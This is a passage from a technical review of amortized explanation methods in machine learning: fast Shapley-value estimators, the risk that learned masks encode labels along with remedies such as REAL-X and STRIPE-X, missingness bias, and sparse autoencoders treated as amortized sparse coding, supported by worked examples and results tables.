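where the error is the distance between predicted and exact scores, L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), or about 5.9 for 196 patches. Reducing the loss therefore does push the scores toward the right ones. However, the bound can't certify a finished explainer, because L* is unknown and usually above zero. In the two-feature example, even the exact values miss the model's output by 0.05 on each subset.

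On 1,000 Imagenette photographs, ViT Shapley had a Deletion score of 0.691, where lower is better. The best of ten other methods scored 0.779, and a random ranking scored 0.951. The gap was larger on X-rays that the classifier had labeled abnormal, at 0.307 against 0.537. ViT Shapley's estimates of Shapley values were about as accurate as those KernelSHAP produced after running the model 120,000 times. ViT Shapley was also far better at finding evidence for classes other than the correct one. Most of the other methods gave much the same map for every class.

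### Learning from cheap, noisy scores

Copying quick, rough estimates, as *Stochastic Amortization* does, seems like a bad idea, since nobody wants an explainer that reproduces noise. To see why it can work, take one score of one input. Write a for its true value, ã for the noisy label, E[ã] for the label's average over many random draws and p for the explainer's prediction. Then

E[(p − ã)²] = E[( (p − E[ã]) + (E[ã] − ã) )²] = (p − E[ã])² + Var(ã).

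The cross term disappears because E[ã] − ã averages to zero. The variance does not depend on p, so the best prediction is p = E[ã]. If the labels are unbiased, E[ã] equals a and the best prediction is the true score. If the labels are off by b on average, the best prediction is a + b, and collecting more labels will not remove this error.

In the two-feature example, sampling one random ordering gives the first feature a score of 0.2 or 0.3 with equal probability. If the explainer predicts p, its average squared error is (p − 0.25)² + 0.0025, which is lowest at the true value of 0.25. A sampler that always adds the first feature first would return 0.2 every time. An explainer trained on those labels could reach zero loss, but it would learn the wrong score.

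Noisy labels can still make the explainer less accurate. For a simple linear explainer, *Stochastic Amortization* proves an upper bound on the remaining error. This bound grows with the variance of the labels and shrinks with the number of training steps. The argument above concerns an average over many labels, but the experiments used one label per training example, so the explainer has to average out the noise across similar inputs. A network that memorized its labels would memorize the noise too.

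In the main experiment, the target model was a vision transformer that classified Imagenette photographs divided into 196 patches. The labels came from KernelSHAP with as few as 512 samples, and the reference scores used a million. Even with the noisiest labels, the explainer's predictions were clearly more accurate than the labels. Their error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, roughly ten times as many as the labels used. Labels from SGD-Shapley, a sampler with a known bias, gave poor results, as expected from the derivation.

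*Stochastic Amortization* compared amortization with explaining each image separately, giving both approaches the same total computation. Explaining images separately used 2,440 samples per image, while amortization used 2,257 and the remaining computation for training. Amortization had the lower error at every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with dataset size. Training on noisy labels was about as accurate as FastSHAP for the same computation. This makes a poor result for FastSHAP from Yang and colleagues look less damaging. In their experiment on Yelp, FastSHAP reached a correlation of only 0.18 with the reference scores, but they could fit only small batches with 32 subsets per text into memory.

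The same method works for data valuation, which scores training examples by their effect on a model's accuracy. With five samples per CIFAR-10 image, the raw estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference values, and the explainer trained on them reached 0.81. On two tabular datasets, the benefit was small with only 250 examples. LIME, another scoring method, was also harder to amortize because the size of its scores varies a lot between inputs.

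### Finding the inputs where the fast score is poor

Monteiro Paes and colleagues try to detect inputs where the fast explanation is poor, like the lukewarm pizza review, and use extra computation only on those. They propose two ways to estimate how inaccurate an explanation is.

- Deep uncertainty trains the explainer several times (20 in the experiments) with different random seeds. It measures the variance of each feature's score across the copies and averages over the features. If the copies disagree, the explanation is suspect.
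- Learned uncertainty trains a separate network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's scores and sampled ones. It needs only one explainer.

The user then chooses what share of inputs should keep the fast explanation, say 80 percent. The method uses separate calibration data to find the uncertainty level that 80 percent of inputs fall below, and it flags any later input whose uncertainty is above that level.

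Both measures can be wrong. Twenty explainers trained on the same biased labels could agree on the same wrong scores. Learned uncertainty uses sampled scores as its standard, so it may flag an input because the sampler is noisy there rather than because the explainer is wrong.

For a flagged input, the obvious remedy is to discard the fast scores g and use sampled scores m. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead treat g as an initial guess and mix the two:

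final scores = λ × g + (1 − λ) × m.

They group the calibration inputs into bands of similar uncertainty and find the best λ for each band. Since the true scores are unavailable, they aim for a second set of sampled scores, m′, which gives

λ = Σ (m − m′) · (m − g) / Σ ‖m − g‖²,

with sums over the inputs in the band. If the errors of g, m and m′ are independent and average to zero, this formula comes to roughly σ² / (σ² + e²), where σ² is the average squared error of m and e² is that of g. So the worse the sampler, the more weight the initial guess gets. For example, if e² is 0.03 and σ² is 0.01, then λ is 0.25 and the mixture's squared error is 0.0075, lower than either one alone.

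Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on 4,000 examples from each of four datasets. The first two datasets are tabular, and the other two contain texts that language models had classified. The table shows the amortized explainer's average squared error over all inputs, and an upper bound on that average for the half of the inputs with the lowest uncertainty.

| Task of the target model | All inputs | Least uncertain half |
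|---|---|---|
| Predict income from census data | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Predict how widely people share a news article | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Classify Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Detect toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The flags work very well for the census data and toxic text, but they remove only about a fifth of the error for news articles. On the two text tasks, sorting inputs by learned uncertainty works almost as well as sorting them by true error.

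On the news and toxic text data, the sampled scores were worse on average than the fast ones. Replacing the fast scores with sampled ones for flagged inputs therefore increased the error, but mixing the two also reduced it. Mixing improved the worst explanations as well. With sampled scores mixed in for 20 percent of the Yelp reviews, the worst 4 percent of explanations matched the reference ranking better than the worst 10 percent had before.

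This loses much of the speed. For the text tasks, the sampler used 12 random orderings, so a 100-word review takes 1,201 runs of the model. Running the sampler on a fifth of such reviews brings the average to about 240 runs per review, so the method suits a batch of documents better than a live service. All the tests used data similar to the training data, and it is less clear that the flags would catch errors on unfamiliar inputs.

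### Newer estimators

Some recent work builds the scores into the model. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViaSHAP, a network that outputs a score for every feature and then adds the scores up to get its prediction. It trains on the usual prediction loss plus a FastSHAP-style loss. Across 25 tabular datasets, the best version showed no statistically significant difference in performance from XGBoost, a leading method for such data. Its scores were also significantly more accurate than those of a FastSHAP explainer trained on the same model. But ViaSHAP can't explain a model that already exists. Its scores can also divide the prediction wrongly among the features, even though they always sum to it.

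Other researchers want to avoid training for each new dataset. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) extends ViaSHAP to pretrained models that adapt to new tables. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) is meant to estimate Shapley scores for new tables without access to the model behind the predictions. This explainer would have to infer the scores from patterns in the data, so it's hard to see how it could detect a model that behaves unusually.

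The most informative recent comparison is in *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026). It extends FastSHAP to neural operators, networks that predict physical quantities such as water levels or airflow across a region. The explainer scores how much each part of the region contributed to the prediction at one point, and it works on grids of different sizes without retraining. The paper compares it with methods including integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and RegressionMSR. RegressionMSR is a newer sampling method from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) that fits a model to the sampled outputs to reduce noise. The table shows correlations with reference scores that RegressionMSR produced with far more computation.

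| Problem and number of grid points | OperatorSHAP | KernelSHAP | RegressionMSR | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation (a simple model of flow), 256 | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.596 | 0.997 |
| Shallow water, 64 | 0.996 | 0.970 | 0.949 | 0.729 |
| Shallow water, 1,024 | 0.923 | 0.136 | 0.910 | 0.898 |
| Flow around a cylinder, 64 | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.916 |

No method is best in every setting. The two samplers were limited to 1,024 to 2,048 model runs per explanation, and Stiller and colleagues note that with enough runs, RegressionMSR could reach any desired accuracy. Integrated gradients needs no training and did about as well as OperatorSHAP on most of the problems, but took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long. Unlike OperatorSHAP, it fails when the output is a yes-or-no decision, because the gradient is then zero.

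Accuracy is still difficult to check for large inputs. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained similar explainers for game-playing agents but could compare their estimates with exact values only in small games.

OperatorSHAP takes less computation overall, including training, than the method it replaces only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem and the method. FastSHAP reaches that point after hundreds of images, though the two figures come from different tasks, and Stiller and colleagues counted model runs instead of minutes. They concede that few people outside industry will need so many explanations before the model changes. A company that attaches an explanation to every prediction can easily need that many.

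## Can a learned mask reveal the answer instead of explaining it?

A mask can reveal the label through its position alone, as in the digit experiment where a single pixel was enough for 96 percent accuracy. Suppose an explainer has to show what makes a photograph a cat or a dog. It keeps only the top left pixel of every cat photograph and only the top right pixel of every dog photograph, and both pixels show blank background. A predictor trained alongside the explainer can still label every photograph correctly by checking which corner is visible. Researchers call this encoding. The explainer classifies the photograph itself and passes the label to the predictor through the mask.

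L2X and INVASE both train explainer and predictor together, and the objective permits encoding. In its general form, joint training minimizes

L = −ln q(y | masked input) + λ × (number of parts kept),

where q is the predictor and y the label (L2X uses a fixed limit instead of the price λ). Take λ = 0.01, and suppose that an honest mask needs 40 pixels of ears and whiskers to make the predictor 95 percent confident. Its loss is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. The corner pixel makes the predictor 100 percent confident, for a loss of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. Nothing in L requires the visible pixels to contain any evidence, and the predictor trains only on masks that this explainer produces, so it's free to learn what their positions mean.

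A 784-pixel image allows 784 one-pixel masks, more than enough to encode which of ten digits it shows. There are 307,721 masks with up to two pixels, enough to encode finely graded probabilities as well. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts as there are classes, the masks with the lowest loss keep at most one part.

They also describe a less obvious form of encoding. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, the best guide to the risk of death may be a heart scan if troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray if it is normal. An explainer can keep the scan in the first case and the X-ray in the second. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image was kept, so keeping troponin as well would only add to the loss. The mask shows relevant evidence but leaves out a measurement that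 matters for every patient.

The same thing happens with text. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows an admittedly cherry-picked beer review for which the explainer selected only a period and the predictor correctly answered "positive". The paper also tests a predictor trained on random fragments covering about a tenth of each review. It reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training reviews, while a predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58 percent from the same fragments. The predictor trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, so most of this was probably memorization. Joint training can turn such accidental patterns into a code, because the loss falls when the explainer produces them more consistently.

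Liu and colleagues look for these codes by training an attacker to pick words from a negative review that make the predictor answer "positive", and words from a positive review that make it answer "negative". If the predictor treats a period as a code for "positive", the attacker only has to select a period. The attacks usually worked on ordinary predictors. When training also pushed the predictor to give both labels equal probability on the attacker's selections, the success rate fell to about 50 percent. The explainer's selections also matched the words marked by human annotators more closely in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, with F1 gains of between 0.9 and 9 points.

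### A judge trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues proposed a separate predictor, EVAL-X, to evaluate finished masks. During EVAL-X's training, each part of the input is shown or hidden by a coin flip, regardless of what the input shows. The top left corner is then visible as often in cats as in dogs, so its visibility doesn't help predict the label. The best prediction EVAL-X can learn is the true probability of the label given the values of the visible parts. When the visible part is a blank corner pixel, that probability is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69 + 0.01 = 0.70. The honest mask now has the lower loss, at 0.45.

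REAL-X trains its explainer against a judge of this kind, called the predictor. Each training step updates the predictor on random masks and separately updates the explainer to find small masks that let the predictor output the right label. The predictor never trains on the explainer's masks, so the two networks can't jointly learn to encode the label in the choice of mask. For comparison, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same optimization technique but trains the two networks jointly.

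The first test used synthetic data with eleven features, in which the sign of the eleventh controls which of the others determine the label. REAL-X selected the eleventh feature every time. INVASE selected it in 38 to 47 percent of cases, L2X in 24 to 62 percent and BASE-X in 25 to 35 percent. But REAL-X included more irrelevant features than INVASE, up to 11 percent of its selections compared with 3 percent.

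The other two tests used handwritten digits and chest X-rays that were either normal or showed an enlarged heart. The table compares the accuracy of each method's own predictor with that of EVAL-X on the same masks. The last column shows how two radiologists ranked the masks for 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis (1 is best).

| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X | Average rank |
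|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 3.57 |

The four methods look equally good when scored with their own predictors. When scored with EVAL-X, the three jointly trained methods fall to near chance on the X-rays, and L2X does on the digits too. This test favors REAL-X because its predictor is trained the same way as EVAL-X. The radiologists' ranking doesn't share this bias, but it reflects what a doctor would find useful, which may differ from what a classifier uses.

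But a high EVAL-X score doesn't rule out encoding. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) took the label a classifier gave a movie review and picked the words in the review most typical of that label, without looking at how the classifier had reached it. Given ten words per review, EVAL-X got 83.7 percent right, compared with 92.5 percent for the classifier on full reviews. With 100 words, the gap nearly disappeared. Anyone with access to EVAL-X can get an even higher score by searching each review for a single word that produces the desired answer.

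### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a statistical condition. Let v be a set of parts and a their values, and let E_v be 1 if the explainer selects exactly v and 0 otherwise. The explainer is encoding if, for selections that occur with more than zero probability,

P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

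The right side is the probability of the label given only the visible values. The left side also takes into account that the explainer chose these parts. For the blank top left pixel, the probability of "cat" is 0.5 on the right and 1 on the left. An explainer that always keeps the same parts can't encode the label, since its choice carries no information.

The definition also covers the words Hsia and colleagues picked. If a review says that the writer's day was terrible but the movie was not great, an explainer could infer from "not great" that the review is negative and then select "terrible", which is stronger evidence by itself but describes the day.

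Puli and colleagues use the definition to check how existing scores treat encoding. One of their examples amounts to three fair coins, a, b and c, each showing 0 or 1. The label has a 90 percent chance of matching a if c is 1, and of matching b if c is 0. An explainer that keeps only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0 is encoding, because its choice reveals c.

ROAR, a well-known score, hides the selected parts and retrains a model on the rest. The worse the retrained model does, the better the explanation scores. When c is 1 and the explainer selects a, the remaining coins b and c carry no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets a perfect score. The same happens with FRESH, which, as the paper describes it, deletes the selected parts instead of hiding them.

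EVAL-X is a partial improvement. Its score here is the average logarithm of the probability that a perfect judge gives to the label. A judge that receives only a has to average over c, so it gives 70 percent (halfway between 90 and 50) to the label that matches a. But when the explainer selects a, the label matches it 90 percent of the time, so the score is 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.44. The table shows the other cases, calculated the same way. The last column is STRIPE-X, a score that Puli and colleagues propose.

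| Parts kept | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the coin it points to | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin c points to | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that when the size of an explanation isn't limited, the one with the best EVAL-X score never encodes the answer. But if the explanation can include only one coin, the encoding explanation scores higher than both non-encoding ones. Limits like this are common because people want short explanations.

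STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E_v; y | x_v),

where I is the mutual information between the explainer's choice and the label once the visible values are known, averaged over explanations. It is zero exactly when the explainer is not encoding. With a large enough α (20 in the table and in their experiments), an encoding explanation scores below every honest one. Honest explanations never score below −0.69 when there are two equally likely labels, so a lower score is a warning sign.

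Puli and colleagues then tested REAL-X on images made of four patches, two with a color and two with a photograph of a cat or dog. The color determined which photograph set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always kept the photograph that set the label and left out the color. Training against random masks had removed the incentive to use meaningless codes like the corner pixels, but encoding the color in the choice of photograph was still the best way to satisfy a tight limit.

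They found similar behavior when the language model Llama 3 selected words to explain its reading of short reviews. Some reviews ended by telling the reader to swap the adjectives for the day and the movie. In over 70 percent of cases, the model selected the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which one was right, although the prompt asked for every word the selection depended on.

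### Inputs unlike anything in training

FEX and AHA run the target model itself on the masked input. Training never changes that model, so it can't learn a code jointly with the explainer. But masked images are unfamiliar to the target model, and it can answer wrongly. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labeled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the label to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible. The classifier was biased toward "healthy" on masked scans.

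This can make a mask include too little or too much. If a black image is already classified as healthy, an explainer penalized for each part it includes could explain every healthy scan with an empty mask. A scan with a tumor might need extra tissue around the tumor, only to offset the effect of the black patches.

Hsia and colleagues showed how much scores can depend on such inputs. They wrapped a classifier in a program that detects whether it has received a full review, only the selected words or only the remaining ones, and adjusts the reported confidence to raise the score. The wrapper changed nothing on full reviews, but it raised the combined score of randomly selected words from −0.05 to 0.77, out of a maximum of 1. For comparison, the established method LIME scored 0.37 on the unwrapped classifier.

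A more natural filler is an obvious remedy, but the choice of filler changes what the explanation means. Take the classifier that recognizes polar bears only by the snow, and a mask that keeps only the bear. Gray filler removes the snow, so the classifier no longer predicts "polar bear" and the explainer has to include the snow in the mask. This result is faithful, provided the gray doesn't push the classifier toward some other class. If a generative model fills in a plausible background, it will probably generate snow. The classifier then predicts "polar bear", and the mask passes as sufficient although the classifier ignores the bear. Natural fillers therefore make visible parts seem sufficient when the prediction depends on hidden parts that usually accompany them. EVAL-X has the same tendency because it learns a probability averaged over all plausible contents of the hidden parts.

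A third option is to draw each hidden value at random from other examples. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) uses this to make joint training safer. A predictor can recognize a fixed filler such as zero and read the mask from it, which is much harder with random values. Ellinson and colleagues prove that encoding through the filler is impossible if the mask is all-or-nothing and the replacements follow the true distribution given the visible parts. Their method relaxes both conditions, blending each value with a random one drawn without regard to the other values.

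On synthetic data much like that of Jethani and colleagues, Hide&Seek and REAL-X typically found the deciding feature every time, while INVASE found it about 51 percent of the time and L2X about 58 percent. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train and run, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. Its protection against revealing the answer through the mask is probably weaker for photographs, because a smooth patch of real sky would stand out among random pixels and show where the mask is.

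Other remedies change how the model handles missing parts. One option is to retrain it on masked inputs, although the explanation then describes the retrained model. Another is to block attention to hidden patches, as ViT Shapley does. MCal, a method from Sridhar and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output. It replaces z, the list of raw class scores for a masked input, with Wz + b. It fits W and b so that the corrected answer matches the model's answer on the complete input.

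The bias measure compares how often the model chose each class on masked and on complete inputs, with zero meaning no difference. On one of the three imaging datasets, the bias was 0.170 with black patches, 0.097 with patches of the average color, 0.150 with blocked attention and 0.009 with MCal. Retraining also removed most of the bias. On two tabular datasets, a model's built-in support for missing values made the bias worse. MCal takes little compute and seems useful, but the measure only compares class totals, and a correction can balance the totals while getting individual scans wrong. MCal's training target is also questionable for masks that hide the tumor, since "tumor" still counts as the right answer.

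### The judge is an approximation too

The guarantees for EVAL-X and STRIPE-X assume a perfect judge, one that gives the right probability for every possible set of visible parts. A real judge is a trained network, so its probabilities can be wrong. With eleven features there are only 2,048 sets, so Jethani and colleagues could train a separate model for each and compare the results with EVAL-X's. EVAL-X scored every method too low, by at most 0.027 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and REAL-X ranked first either way. A 784-pixel image has about 10²³⁶ sets, which makes this check impossible.

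Random masks also cover the possible sizes unevenly. If a coin flip decides each of 784 pixels, about 392 stay visible, rarely more than 40 above or below that. The judge's training data then almost never includes a mask that leaves 40 pixels visible, let alone one, so small masks are as far outside that data as gray photographs are for an ordinary classifier. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) uses a better scheme for its own masked predictors. It draws a hiding rate between 0 and 100 percent for each example and hides features at that rate, with extra cases in which everything is hidden or everything is visible. This covers masks of all sizes, but only a tiny fraction of the possible masks of each size.

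Correlated features may make the judge's task harder. In the three settings with a deciding feature, REAL-X found 88 to 98 percent of the relevant features when Ellinson and colleagues used independent synthetic features, but only 48 to 79 percent when they replaced these with real credit card records. Hide&Seek still found 87 to 96 percent on the real records, but around a third of the features it selected were irrelevant.

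STRIPE-X needs a second learned model to estimate how predictable the explainer's choices are. Puli and colleagues warn that errors in this estimate can give a terrible score to an explanation that doesn't encode the answer when α is large, while a small α can fail to rule out encoding. Some errors in the judge are easy to spot, because with a perfect judge, hiding part of the input can never improve the average score. They cite an experiment on retinal photographs in which heavily masked images scored better than complete ones.

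## In what sense is a sparse autoencoder an amortized explainer?

Masks and Shapley values explain a model's output in terms of its input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead explains an activation by rewriting it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept, such as chocolate in recipes.

The idea rests on the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. An activation with 2,304 dimensions can have at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have far more that are nearly perpendicular. Concepts represented by these directions overlap slightly, so each active concept adds a little false evidence for others. This interference is manageable as long as only a few concepts are active at a time.

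In symbols, a = Dz, where a is the activation, each column of D is the direction of one concept, and z lists how strongly each concept is active. Most entries of z are zero. Because D has more columns than rows, infinitely many z produce the same a. But results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, show that a search can still find the right z if few enough of its entries are nonzero.

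*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, by Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, illustrates how many more dimensions a linear readout needs than a nonlinear search to recover the same concepts. Ignoring constant factors, with a million concepts and 100 active at once, the search needs about 920 dimensions and the linear readout about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000, so it could store every concept as a direction and a linear readout would still fail to recover them reliably.

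### From a search to a single step

Sparse coding, a technique that grew out of research on vision in the 1990s, solves a separate problem for each activation:

for this a, find the z that minimizes ‖a − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction Dz. The second is a penalty of λ per unit of strength, which pushes most entries of z to zero. If the dictionary is unknown, sparse coding alternates between solving for the codes z of many activations with D fixed and adjusting D to reduce the remaining error. Every direction must have a length of at most 1, since longer directions would allow smaller strengths and so lower the penalty.

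FISTA, a widely used solver, starts from z = 0 and typically runs for 100 to 300 rounds. Each round computes the residual a − Dz, the part of the activation that the code does not yet explain, and strengthens the directions that point the same way as the residual. A direction is therefore strengthened only for what the others have left unexplained. The round then reduces every strength by a small fixed amount and sets the weakest to zero.

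An SAE replaces this search with an encoder, which consists of one matrix multiplication and a threshold:

z = σ(Wa + b), and â = Dz + c.

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero, and â is the reconstruction. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this standard form. Training adjusts W, b, D and c together to minimize

the average of ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ over many activations.

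For any one activation, this is the sparse coding objective with a constant c added to the reconstruction, except that a single encoder has to supply the codes for all activations. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes the SAE as an amortized form of sparse coding. The encoder resembles the first round of FISTA started from z = 0, which multiplies a by the transpose of D and applies a threshold. An SAE performs only this one round, with weights trained to make it as good as possible.

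Types of SAE differ mainly in the activation function σ. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. TopK keeps only the k largest values, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

Unlike the explainers in the previous sections, an SAE has to learn the vocabulary of its explanations, which is its dictionary of directions. It can therefore fail because the dictionary contains the wrong directions or because the encoder chooses a worse code than the dictionary allows. The amortization gap measures only the second failure, because it compares the encoder with a per-input search over the same dictionary.

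The objective doesn't measure how the target model uses the activation, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the model uses the features. It also scores each activation separately. In a vision model, neighboring patches often show the same object, but the loss doesn't reward explaining them with the same features. Mencattini and colleagues found that a feature is often inactive on some patches inside the object it should cover. When they added a preference for agreement between neighbors, with an allowance for local detail, SAEs recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings.

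### Three concepts in two dimensions

A small case shows why a single step can't always find the right code. Let A, B and C be directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and suppose that at most two of the concepts are active at a time. The encoder's unit for A outputs σ(w · a + b), where σ is ReLU. It should output 1 for A alone and also for A + B and A + C, because A has strength 1 in all three. This requires

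w · A + b = 1, w · (A + B) + b = 1 and w · (A + C) + b = 1.

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w · B = 0 and w · C = 0. Since B and C point in different directions within a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, so w = 0. The first equation then gives b = 1, and the unit outputs 1 for every activation, including B alone.

A trained encoder has to compromise. One natural choice is w = A with b = 0:

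| Activation | True strength of A | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A + B | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4A + B | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

B lowers the unit's output because it points partly away from A (A · B = −0.5), and in the third row it keeps the unit inactive even though A is present. Changing the unit's weights can't fix this, because the activations that contain A fill a 240-degree sector of the plane and the unit can only be active on one side of a straight line.

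Solving for each input separately gets all four rows right. Since A + B + C = 0, adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the activation they rebuild, and no other change to the strengths has this property. For example, (1, 1, 0), (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (2, 2, 1) all rebuild A + B exactly. The penalty is smallest for (1, 1, 0), the correct code. The penalty also lowers the strengths by up to λ, an error that vanishes as λ approaches zero. The example assumes that strengths can't be negative, as is usual in SAEs. Otherwise −1 times C would rebuild A + B with a smaller penalty.

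*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version for N concepts in M dimensions, where M is less than N and at least two concepts can be active together. If the encoder is given each concept alone, its scores before the threshold form the rows of an N-by-N table. For the encoder to be correct, the diagonal must hold the true strengths. The scores for a pair of concepts are the sum of two rows, and they can be right only if every entry off the diagonal is zero. The table then has rank N, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. But the encoder computes all the scores from M numbers, so the rank can be at most M.

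The theorem shows that no one-step encoder can exactly recover every possible sparse code, but it does not establish how large or common the errors are. O'Neill and colleagues point to earlier results in which a one-step encoder that starts close to the right dictionary succeeds on most random codes. The proof also does not cover encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, extend the result to noisy data, where the best possible answer is the probability that a concept is active. If the concept's direction partly overlaps with another's, no function of a single weighted sum of the activation gives that probability. They compare the problem to wet grass, which suggests either rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely,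 although the grass is just as wet as before. One fixed weighted sum can't fully capture how the meaning of one clue depends on another. This result covers ReLU and JumpReLU but not TopK, in which whether a feature is active depends on the values of all the others.

### What richer encoders gain

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 concepts, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They compared the SAE with per-input search and with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), encoders with an extra hidden layer. The score was the average correlation between each true concept and its best match among the learned features, so a perfect score is 1.

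When the encoders were trained directly on the true codes, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE. When the encoders were given the true dictionary instead, MLPs scored nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE, and a per-input search that started from the SAE's codes did best. When each method had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes over 10 percent better than the others. Sparse coding and the MLPs learned dictionaries about 10 percent better than the SAE's.

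MLPs need more computation per training step than the SAE, but they overtook it at about the same total computation regardless of width. In a larger test, with 1,000 concepts in 200 dimensions, that total was about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations. The SAE is the better choice below that total, while the MLPs' lead above it was slightly larger than in the small test.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 directions. The table's counts of operations per activation come from applying their formulas for computation to these sizes, with 100 steps for the search. The description score measures how well a language model, given a short written description of a feature, can predict when that feature is active.

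| Method | Operations per activation | Reconstruction error | Active features | Median description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 52 million | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 324 million | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Per-input search | 5.2 billion | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder beats the SAE on error, sparsity and description score, but uses about six times as much computation. This is good evidence against the common assumption that encoders must be simple for their features to be interpretable. But researchers worry that a powerful encoder will find features that the target model does not use, and none of these measures tests for that. O'Neill and colleagues did not optimize the search for this scale, so their results may understate how well it can perform.

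Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the error comes from the encoder in larger language models. He froze each trained dictionary and replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, a search that adds one direction at a time and then refits all the strengths. The score measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. It is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the result is as bad as replacing the activation with zeros. Most of his dictionaries save memory by allowing each direction only a few nonzero entries out of 2,048.

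| Dictionary | Qwen2.5-3B, encoder | Qwen2.5-3B, search | Llama-3.2-1B, encoder | Llama-3.2-1B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 directions, 7 nonzero entries each | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| 16,384 directions, 102 nonzero entries each | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 816 ordinary directions | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

The search always helps, and it helps most with the most restricted dictionary. For an ordinary SAE, the gap between the search and the encoder is probably smaller than in the first two rows, where the encoder has to reuse the dictionary's weights. It is probably larger than in the last row, because 816 directions in 2,048 dimensions need not involve superposition. The encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per second and the search about 13,000, so Mendoza-Smith recommends the search only for offline analysis.

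### When the dictionary is wrong

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested SAEs on familiar concepts in new combinations. In their smallest test, three concepts share two dimensions. The training data pairs the first concept with the second and the second with the third, and the test data pairs the first with the third. The SAE explained the new activations using only the combinations from training, even with the enlarged encoder mentioned earlier, but per-input sparse coding recovered all three concepts.

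The larger tests had between 50 and 10,000 concepts, usually with ten active at a time. Whenever one particular concept was active in training, the concepts active with it came from one half of the others, and in the test they came from the other half. A simple classifier then used each method's codes to predict whether that concept's strength was above 0.5. With codes from FISTA using the true dictionary, the classifier was about 97 percent accurate on the new combinations at every size, so the activations do contain the necessary information. SAE codes were no more useful overall than the raw activations. Sparse coding that learned its own dictionary was more accurate than a linear readout of the raw activations with up to 500 concepts (92 percent versus 83 percent), but less accurate with more.

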